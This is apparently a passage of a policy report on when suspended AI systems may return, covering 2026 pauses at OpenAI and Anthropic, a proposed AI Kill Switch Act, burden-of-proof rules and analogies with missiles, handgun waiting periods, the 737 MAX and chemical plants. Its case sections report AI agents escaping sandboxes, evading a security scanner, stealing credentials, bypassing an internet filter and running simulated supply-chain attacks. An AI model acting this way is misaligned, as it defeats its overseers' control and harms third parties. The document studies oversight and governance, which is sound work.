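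OpenAI slowed Astra's release partly because of the attack and partly because its tests suggested that the model might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the attack and suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

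During the pause, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and removed vulnerable services that many workloads had shared. It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

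The new model, Astra, did better in OpenAI's published tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56 per cent of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In a larger simulation using over 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what such results show.

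These figures compare two different models, so they don't show how a pause affected a single model. OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so much of the improvement may have been under way before July.

An outside test also points in the other direction. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. AISI counted completed attacks, so some of the difference may reflect Astra's greater skill. OpenAI had modelled its own test on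 an attack it had spent weeks studying, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of shortcut while still taking others.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

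The September incident is the clearest recurrence among these cases. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening the barrier between its agents and the internet, but an agent still got through. The known result was a conversation with a chatbot, whereas the July agents stole credentials and private code. The new safeguards may have made escapes rarer or less harmful without preventing them all, but two incidents are too few to tell, particularly since the September agent may have had no reason to do anything worse.

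Anthropic, by contrast, had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February. In mid-August, it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, however, Anthropic had reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These pauses are compatible with its earlier statement, since a company can stop its most dangerous exercises and continue to train the model on others.

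### Why the cases cannot settle the question

| Case | Trigger | Duration | Change before return | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (deployed) | Reported bypass; fear of foreign military use | About 18 days for Fable 5; two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users | New classifier; promises to the government | Unverified claim of a new bypass within days |
| OpenAI's long-running model (internal use) | Model evaded its sandbox and a security scanner | Not disclosed | Further training; new tests; monitoring of whole sessions | No serious case in several weeks, according to OpenAI |
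| OpenAI's summer pause (training and testing) | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's cyber capability | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run | Stricter isolation; wider monitoring; more alignment training | Agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September |
| OpenAI's September pause (training and testing) | Agent's escape on 20 September, or the summer's incidents | No fixed end | Additional safeguards required | Too early to tell |
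| Anthropic's summer pause (training and testing) | Probably security incidents during tests | Several weeks | Work on security and alignment | Unclear |

Only the first three cases include much information about what happened afterward. Even if none of the three had led to a recurrence, that would be weak evidence about the next suspension. It would not rule out a 63 per cent chance of serious recurrence after a return, because at that rate three returns in a row would still go well about one time in twenty.

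Companies also tend to suspend a system just after something has gone wrong. If serious incidents are rare and partly due to chance, a quiet period will usually follow one even if nobody repairs the system. A company that compares the week before a suspension with the weeks after it will then credit the repair with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

The number of reported problems also depends on how hard people look for them. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted. When it returned, it was famous and a new programme was inviting researchers to attack it, so it could have attracted more jailbreak reports even if it had become safer. At OpenAI, wider monitoring would reveal incidents that previously went unnoticed, which could raise the count even if the danger had fallen.

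Several things also changed at once. Anthropic added the classifier, began working more closely with the government, and returned to a market where attackers had read weeks of news coverage about "fix this code". OpenAI changed its networks, monitoring and training together. If either company's systems did become safer, it is unclear from the record which change was responsible.

A useful comparison would need a similar system that its developer repaired without taking it offline. Opus 4.8 stayed in service throughout June, but it was less capable than Fable 5 and had different safeguards, so differences between the two could have many causes. Developers can measure the effect of the repair alone much more easily. A suspended model's weights survive, so its developer can run the old and new versions on isolated computers and test both against the same attacks, including some that the people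 who made the repair have never seen. Repeating these tests for many suspensions, and for many repairs made online, would start to show how much the time offline contributes to safety.

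## Who decides that a system may return, and on what evidence?

Even after a developer has thoroughly tested a repaired model, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to return it to service. Few laws on stopping AI systems specify who makes that decision.

### Why stopping and restarting need different rules

Someone who sees a hazard may have only minutes to act and little evidence, so safety rules often let many people begin the shutdown process. California's rules for oil refineries, as Perez describes them, allow any employee to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of a unit to order one.

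A restart can usually wait until people have found out what went wrong, repaired it and tested the repair. A mistaken restart exposes the public to a known hazard. The people who ordered the stop may be poor judges of when to end it. An official may not want to admit that the stop was unnecessary, while a developer loses money every day its system is offline. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department both imposed and lifted the controls, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding to justify them.

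A restart rule has to specify which person or body decides and what evidence they need. It has to assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It also has to specify when a suspension order lapses if nobody renews it, and who can review the decision.

Older safety laws differ on who decides that a suspension may end, and on what evidence. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order without first going to court if a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it set no date for the plane's return and later required specific corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again.

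### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu. The draft dated 13 July 2026 applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It covers companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

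These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, and would have to consider both milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving its users to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

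The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
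- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The power would fit the events of 2026 poorly. Amazon's researchers persuaded Fable 5 to help with a task it should have declined, which is hard to place in any of the four categories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued goals nobody had given them, but they were taking part in an evaluation. Lawyers could argue over whether an attack on another company is still structured testing, since the draft defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

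A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a running system generates), notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site. Because the company must preserve the weights, any stop under the bill could be reversed, and investigators could run the model again to reproduce the failure.

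The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

These procedures are designed to test whether the Secretary was right to issue the order, and their deadlines make it hard to show that the danger has since gone. The petition process ends after seven days at most, but Fable 5 took about eighteen days to return with its new classifier. A company in Anthropic's position would have had to petition before it had a repair to show. If the repair took more than 60 days, the company would also have missed the deadline for going to court.

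Counting silence as refusal lets officials keep a system offline by doing nothing. The rule does at least give the company an answer within a week, so it knows it has to go to court. But treating silence as consent would put more pressure on officials to examine the petition.

The draft doesn't expressly say how an order ends. It has no expiry date and no test for return, and it doesn't name anyone to certify a repair. Perez, who cites the bill by its House number, likewise finds no time limit and no conditions for resumption. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order but would have no duty to do so. It is also unclear whether a company that had stopped its system and confirmed the shutdown could restart it without permission. The company could argue that it had carried out the order, but it would risk $20 million a day if a court disagreed.

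The bill is not law. It was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. By early October it had one cosponsor and was before a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

### What existing laws provide

Perez's finding that only seven of forty governance instruments contain binding stopping requirements makes such rules look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which could not bind anyone. Seven of the remaining fifteen, which are national and regional instruments, have a binding requirement. His finding about resumption does not depend on this count, because none of the seven fully describes how a system returns.

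The seven also differ in what they stop. Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and one of two Korean laws target AI systems in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use a system. The table covers the main provisions, using official or unofficial English translations for the Asian laws.

| Provision | Who can order or carry out a stop | What it provides about return |
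|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system, using a built-in stop button or similar procedure | The system must halt in a "safe state"; nothing on restarting |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Nothing |
| Korea, informatization law, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Nothing |
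| Korea, AI law, Article 40 | The science minister, after an investigation | The company must cease or correct the violation |
| Vietnam, AI law, Article 12 | The developer or provider; state agencies | Agencies may require a reassessment |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures, Articles 14 and 21 | The provider, for illegal content; regulators, for the service | Regulators may first order corrections |
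| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI, Articles 24 and 30 | The provider; regulators | The provider must keep records; regulators may first order corrections |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider, by revoking another company's licence | Nothing on restoring the licence |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk even when used as instructed must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the national authority. The Act does not require anyone to approve the system's return, so an organisation that suspended use on its own judgment could apparently also resume on its own judgment. It may do so because its concerns proved unfounded, or only because it wants the service back.

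Article 93 gives the Commission the stronger power to order a company to limit a general-purpose model's availability, take it off the market or recall it. According to Perez, the maximum fine for refusing is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 93 has no provision for ending these measures.

In the EU Act, Article 82 comes closest to a safety test for return. It covers high-risk systems that comply with the law but are still dangerous. The national authority must require the operator to ensure that such a system "no longer presents that risk". This is a better restart condition than legal compliance because it concerns the danger itself, but the article does not specify how much evidence the operator needs or who must check it.

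Korea's emergency shutdown is also clearly meant to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The reason for the shutdown presumably ends when harm is no longer imminent, but the law doesn't assign anyone to confirm that it has ended. Several agencies could request a shutdown of the same system, and it is unclear whether one agency could release a company from another's request.

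Vietnam's law comes closer to a restart procedure. After a serious incident, agencies may require a company to suspend, recall or reassess its system. A reassessment could serve as the test for return, but in the English translation, the law does not require the system to pass it before returning.

China has guidance on recovery as well as powers to suspend AI systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes emergency guidelines for generative AI that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The guidelines divide an emergency into four phases, from prevention to recovery, and call on companies to assess their own response afterwards. A company can learn from such a review, but it doesn't have to prove to anyone else that its service is safe to resume.

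The EU has enacted its duties on high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, but they do not apply yet. The Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese provisions in the table are in force, as is California's.

It is unclear whether any authority has used these powers to stop an AI system. Perez points out that neither the withdrawal of Fable 5 nor Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents relied on a dedicated AI law. In the earlier official stops he describes, authorities used older powers, such as California's power to suspend a driverless-car company's testing permit.

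### Who could certify a repair?

Perez proposes a new emergency power for the agency that oversees an AI system. The agency could order companies to interrupt a specified activity if this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. These orders could go to companies that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to their tools. The agency would give reasons for each order and limit disruption to other users. An order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also set out the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them. Anyone affected could get a prompt review.

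Perez's proposal would fill most of the gaps in the Kill Switch Act, but it leaves the length of the period open and lets each order name the certifier. Choosing the certifier is harder than setting the length. The developer knows the most about the system but also has the most to gain from its return. Regulators depend largely on what the developer tells them, because they are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models themselves.

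California's PAUSE Act, a bill that never became law, would have let the company decide when its chatbot could resume. A companion chatbot would have stopped replying if a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, and stayed silent until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote and decided what to do. The bill did require a review and specify who would conduct it, but the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, which earns money when people keep talking. Review by the operator may be acceptable for one conversation that has to resume quickly, but it is a weak check on restarting a system with millions of users.

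Perez wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models, test methods and safety cases. Evaluators could also contest the developer's findings, and the supervising authority would have to respond. No existing scheme gives evaluators that much power. The EU's scientific panel can warn of a dangerous general-purpose model, but only the Commission can compel access to the model. Connecticut plans a trial from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five approved organisations will check AI models, but developers can decline to take part and the state can't use the results to enforce its laws.

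Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. These evaluators could be well placed to certify a repair because they would already know the system and could start work the day it was suspended. But they would have no legal power to keep the system offline, and their access would depend on a contract with the company they were judging.

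The system must also be unable to distort the evidence that evaluators use. Anthropic's safety policy warns that advanced AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments, and may be able to obscure evidence. A certifier should therefore not rely on a suspended model, or a close relative of it, to design or grade the tests for its return.

Hospitals, banks and other customers can supply some of this evidence, because they often see failures before the developer does. Perez proposes that in the EU, credible evidence from a customer should trigger an official evaluation and a reasoned decision within a fixed time. Customers' records would also be useful for a restart, since testers could use them to replay the situations in which the system failed.

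### Two ways to place the burden of proof

Even a good evaluator will often find the evidence inconclusive. The outcome then depends on whether the default is for the system to return unless the authority shows that it is dangerous, or to stay offline until the developer shows that it is safe.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays invoices for thousands of businesses. A bank discovers that the agent sometimes pays without approval and records an approval that nobody gave. The regulator suspends it. Everyone agrees that the agent may return if it does this in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions. The company repairs the agent, runs 300 realistic test sessions and finds no false approvals.

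The 300 sessions without a failure are too few to show that the agent is safe. An agent that failed once in 500 sessions, twice the permitted rate, would have about a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. The agent therefore stays offline if the company has to show that it is safe. If the regulator has to show that it is dangerous, the agent returns, because there is no sign in those sessions that it is still failing too often.

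The company would need 2,995 sessions without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in that many sessions would be 0.999 to the power of 2,995, or about 5 per cent.

| Test result | Return unless danger is shown | No return until safety is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 300 sessions, no failures | Returns | Stays offline |
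| 3,000 sessions, no failures | Returns | Returns |
| 3,000 sessions, nine failures | Stays offline | Stays offline |

The default therefore decides only the first case. The lenient default will also often let an agent that fails at twice the permitted rate return after 300 tests, while the strict one will often delay an agent that is safe enough. For example, an agent that fails on average once in 5,000 sessions would have a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests, and the company would then have to run more.

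The best reason to make the developer prove that a system is safe is that the developer can get the evidence most easily. It has the model, the records and the engineers who understand them. If the regulator instead has to prove that the system is dangerous, the developer gains by testing as little as possible, since a failure that nobody finds cannot keep the system offline. This problem gets worse the more the regulator depends on the developer for information.

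The best reason for requiring proof of danger to keep a system suspended is that no number of tests can show a general-purpose system to be safe in every use. A cautious or hostile authority can always ask for another test, so a temporary suspension can become a permanent ban without anyone deciding to impose one. Meanwhile, customers lose a service that may no longer be dangerous.

This objection is much weaker when the authority has to set a specific, testable condition in advance. In the invoice case, the company knows that 2,995 clean sessions will be enough, and the regulator cannot raise the number merely because it is nervous. The strict default is then reasonable for a serious danger, particularly one that could cause irreversible harm. It is harder to defend when there is no clear way to test the authority's fear. Laboratory tests of a model's behaviour, for example, could never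 settle whether a foreign army might use it. In such cases, the authority should have to justify keeping the model offline.

An order that expires can combine the two defaults. The regulator would have to show a specific danger to get the order and again to renew it, while the company would have to pass the stated test to end it early. The chip licences described earlier use a stricter version, because the chips stop working unless someone renews their permission.

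Perez's proposal does not settle whether an unfinished test justifies renewing an order. Suppose the order on the invoice agent lasts 14 days, and the company has run only 300 of its 2,995 sessions when it expires. A regulator allowed to renew the order on that basis could set a test that takes years and keep renewing throughout, but if an unfinished test were not enough for renewal, the company could avoid the test by waiting. A workable rule would allow renewal when the original evidence of danger still stands and the company has had a fair chance to finish the test but has not passed it.

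Courts can enforce a rule that officials must justify renewing an AI suspension only if the rule also covers replacement orders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the original ruling had covered only the first order. An official who could not justify renewing an AI suspension might likewise issue a new one, unless the law required new evidence for a second order against the same system.

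## What do delays and suspensions achieve with other hazards?

Developers have suspended too few AI systems to show how much a delay improves safety. Governments and companies have been delaying or interrupting other dangerous activities for much longer, including nuclear launches, handgun sales, airline flights and chemical production. In these cases too, the interruption does not eliminate the hazard, which may return afterward.

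### Missiles that take longer to launch

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a scientific rocket rising from the coast of Norway. The Norwegians had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the crews raised the alarm because a single missile from an American submarine in those waters could have dropped eight nuclear warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes. President Boris Yeltsin consulted his advisers while holding the case used to order a nuclear launch. After about eight minutes, officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea.

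Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, use a 1995 false alarm in Russia to argue for de-alerting, or increasing the time needed to prepare a missile for launch. At the time, the United States and Russia could fire more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour. Both relied on launching after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrived. In the 1995 incident, Russian officers finished checking the alarm only a few minutes before the deadline for responding. If their missiles had needed a day of preparation, they could have waited to see whether the alarm was real.

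The measures that Blair and colleagues discuss differ greatly in how long they take to reverse.

| Measure | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|
| No longer aiming missiles at the other country | Seconds, to reload the target coordinates |
| Pinning open the switches that let a missile's engines ignite | A crew has to enter each silo and remove the pins |
| Disabling the trucks that launch mobile missiles | At least a few hours |
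| Keeping submarines at sea on "modified alert" | About 18 hours |
| Storing the warheads away from the missiles | Weeks |

In 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other's countries. The agreement had little military value because a Russian missile launched by accident without a programmed target would have automatically switched back to its wartime target.

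The United States had gone further three years earlier. At the end of September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George Bush took the country's strategic bombers off alert, and crews soon unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons. He also took 450 land-based missiles and the missiles on ten submarines off alert. This took only a few days. A week later, Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated.

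The 1991 stand-down is good evidence that a government can lengthen its own launch delay quickly, without waiting for a treaty, and that a rival may respond in kind. It is weaker evidence that the delay prevented a disaster. The American missiles were already due for elimination under an arms treaty, so Bush gave up little. Nobody had launched a nuclear missile by accident before 1991 either, so we cannot tell how far the risk fell from the fact that nobody has done so since. The practice also did not spread to the rest of the two arsenals. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), both countries still kept many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes, and American personnel had three or four minutes to judge whether a warning was genuine.

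The main objection to de-alerting is that it could start a race to ready missiles in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to ready their missiles, and one begins six hours before the other. For six hours, it can attack an opponent whose missiles are not yet ready. Both governments know this, so each has a reason to begin early, and each may take the other's preparations as a sign of a coming attack. Unequal delays cause the same problem. If one country needs 24 hours and the other 72, the faster one has a two-day advantage even if they start together.

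Blair and colleagues' plan would reduce the reward for winning such a race. It would leave six American submarines at sea with up to 576 warheads. The submarines would need at least a day to prepare for launch, but an enemy could not find and destroy them in that time, so a successful first strike would still bring retaliation. Satellites and inspectors would also watch for preparations, and electronic seals could reveal whether someone had put back a removed missile part, so neither government would have to act on mere suspicion.

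These protections are uneven. Russia would have only two submarines at sea, carrying 128 to 400 warheads, and a handful of hidden mobile missiles. Neither country could check the readiness of the other's submarines at sea without elaborate new arrangements. Inspections could speed up a race, because a government that sees its rival's crews entering the silos may send in its own. The hidden reserve is therefore the more important protection, because it makes losing the race survivable.

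### Waiting a few days for a handgun

Researchers can't measure the effect of de-alerting because nuclear launches are too rare, but they can measure how a delay affects handgun deaths, which are more common. Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before they can collect the gun.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, examined every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared how gun deaths changed in states that adopted a waiting period with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. Their basic equation is:

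log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β·W + γ·B + other factors

W is 1 if the state has a waiting period in that year and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for background checks on buyers. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole country. The other factors include poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. For gun homicides, β was −0.186. The equation uses logarithms, so a waiting period multiplied the rate by exp(−0.186), or 0.83, a fall of 17 per cent. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent.

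States choose their own laws, so something else might have caused both the law and the fall in deaths. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied waiting periods that the federal government imposed. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required a five-day wait for handguns in states that lacked an instant background check, which created new waiting periods in 19 states. They again estimated a 17 per cent fall in gun homicides, and a 6 per cent fall in gun suicides.

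The Brady Act result is less solid than the matching figures suggest. The Act introduced background checks along with the wait, and the estimate for gun homicides is statistically significant only when the equation accounts for those checks. When Luca and colleagues allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend and included all their other factors, the effect on gun suicides nearly vanished, and suicides by other means rose. The effect on gun homicides shrank to about 12 per cent but remained significant.

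Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*. Using changes in whether delays existed and how long they lasted, they found 2 to 5 per cent fewer gun suicides, no significant rise in other suicides and no significant change in homicides. Their data begin around 1990, two decades later than those of Luca and colleagues, which may explain some of the disagreement.

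Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, avoided the question of why states pass these laws by studying a sudden rise in demand under existing laws. Americans rushed to buy guns after the presidential election of November 2012 and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School that December. Over six months, handgun sales in states with delays were 14 per cent lower than their usual difference from other states would predict. Homicides were 3 per cent lower on the same basis, entirely because there were fewer killings with guns. The 3 per cent figure covers only the extra effect of the delays during the rush, so it does not contradict the much larger estimate for the laws as a whole.

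RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate, which seems fair. A short delay probably prevents some deaths, but the 17 per cent figure is too uncertain to apply to other hazards.

The effect of a repeal is also hard to measure. When Wisconsin ended its 48-hour wait in June 2015, its handgun suicide rate was already rising compared with the eight states that kept their waiting periods (Powell 2026, *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*). In a simple before-and-after comparison, that earlier rise would look like an effect of the repeal. Someone who judges an AI suspension by counting incidents before and after it could make a similar mistake.

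### Does the benefit depend on impulse?

A waiting period could prevent a death because the buyer's anger or despair passes, the chance to use the gun passes, or the buyer never comes back for it. Koenig and Schindler found signs of impulsive buying. In their model, a very short delay causes a large gap in sales between states with and without delays during a rush only if some buyers want a gun today but would not keep wanting one. The sales data fitted this explanation better than one in which buyers had steady plans. The additional killings in states without delays often began with an argument, and many of the women died at home. Koenig and Schindler call this evidence suggestive.

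If the effect does depend on impulse, little of it carries over to deliberate misuse of AI, where a delay is more likely to postpone the harm than to prevent it. The effect also doesn't carry over to an AI agent's own behavior. If a developer stores the agent's weights unchanged and gives it the same task a month later, it is likely to behave much as it did before.

People also make impulsive decisions about AI systems. A manager may rush to restart a model because a rival has just released a product or a large customer is complaining. A compulsory wait of a few days would give colleagues time to object and the manager time to reconsider. A waiting period may therefore do more good when it applies to people who can restart a system than to people who want to misuse it.

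Waiting periods also work less well where buyers have an alternative nearby. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarises a study of American counties from 1991 to 2019, which found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by 2 per cent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. Having such a state within an hour's drive apparently weakened the law, even though many of the people it protects are acting on impulse. Suspending an AI system may be easier to get around, because users can open an account with another AI company in a few minutes.

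### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to the suspension of an AI system, because regulators withdrew a product over a software fault and let it return after a repair. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time.

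The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the MAX after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the nose kept dropping. Boeing began work on a software repair while the aircraft stayed in service. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years.

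The second crash came 132 days after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. By then regulators had known about the faulty software for four months. They had chosen a milder measure that relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. A grounding at any time in those four months would have prevented the second crash, provided it lasted until the repair was ready. The FAA had estimated that another crash in that period was unlikely, which helps explain why it waited. But a small chance of killing more than a hundred people can justify a suspension, particularly when airlines can use other aircraft.

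The MAX stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. The new version acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. The FAA's order of November 2020 also required airlines to separate certain wires, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots had to train for the problem in a simulator. Regulators in Europe, China and elsewhere made their own decisions, and China took much longer than the FAA.

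The return conditions dealt with a known fault but could not guarantee that the aircraft had no others. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, although nobody had died, and let them return within weeks after inspections. The earlier, longer suspension had fixed the software but not the way Boeing built its aircraft. Similarly, a developer may block one jailbreak without changing the testing habits that missed it.

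### Plants that are dangerous to stop and restart

A grounded aircraft can sit safely on the tarmac, but a chemical plant may be most dangerous while its operators are shutting it down or restarting it. Temperatures and pressures change, and workers override automatic controls and carry out steps they rarely practise. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, has repeatedly examined explosions that happened during shutdowns and restarts.

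The worst of them happened on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, where operators were restarting a distillation tower after about a month of maintenance. The Board found that they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without draining any, contrary to the startup instructions. One instrument wrongly showed the level falling, and an alarm failed to sound. The tower normally held a few feet of liquid but filled to about 158 feet. Liquid then burst from a vent and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The dead were contract workers in or around nearby temporary offices, and nobody had warned them that the unit was restarting.

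A plant on standby can also explode. In February 2015, operators at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, put a unit into a standby state called Safe Park. Two days later, flammable vapour that had leaked past a worn valve and through the unit reached equipment that was still switched on and could produce sparks, and the vapour exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the company had relied on safeguards whose condition it could not verify.

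Restarting an AI model is less hazardous in one respect, because engineers load models onto servers every day. The danger comes from what the model reconnects to. An agent suspended halfway through paying a company's invoices might restart from old records and pay some of them twice. If another system took over its work in the meantime, both could act on the same accounts. The operator should check unfinished tasks, permissions and records before reconnecting an agent, and tell customers when it will return. An agent on standby needs the same checks for leftover credentials and programs as one that has just been stopped.

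### What carries over to AI

The cases differ from AI, and from one another, in ways that affect how much a delay can achieve.

| Hazard | Can someone copy it? | How soon could it do harm again? | What can people use instead? | Who can restart it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-alerted missile | Only by building another | Hours to weeks of preparation, then a flight of about 25 minutes | Very little | The government that owns it |
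| Delayed handgun | Only by making another, but shops sell many | As soon as the buyer receives it | Guns from other states or private owners | Nobody has to; the wait simply ends |
| Grounded airliner | Only by building another | On its next flight | Other aircraft, often with better safety records | The airline, with a regulator's approval |
| Stopped chemical plant | Only by building another | During the restart itself | Products from other plants | The operator |
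| Suspended AI model | Yes, by copying its files | Minutes after a restart, though some harms take months | Rival models, if they are good enough | The developer, and anyone else with a copy |

The largest difference between AI models and these other hazards is that models can be copied. A regulator could ground the MAX because only a few hundred existed, each had a registration number, and each needed an airport. Inspectors can likewise count missiles and check that the warheads are in storage. But finding a suspended model's weights in a secure store does not show that nobody has another copy. The methods used to verify nuclear arms control therefore work better for AI chips and data centres, which inspectors can count, than for the models themselves.

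Copying also speeds up repairs. Airlines had to modify and test the MAX one aircraft at a time, while an AI developer can install the same repair on every server it controls within hours. But the repair may be harder to judge. Engineers could trace the MAX crashes to one piece of software and a faulty sensor reading. When an AI agent gets around a security control, its developer may be unable to find one part of the model that caused it. In that case, the developer has to rely more on testing how the model behaves.

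The comparison with missiles is weaker because an AI model can be restarted quickly unless someone has deliberately prevented it. De-alerting relies on physical work that takes time, such as opening a silo or refitting a warhead.

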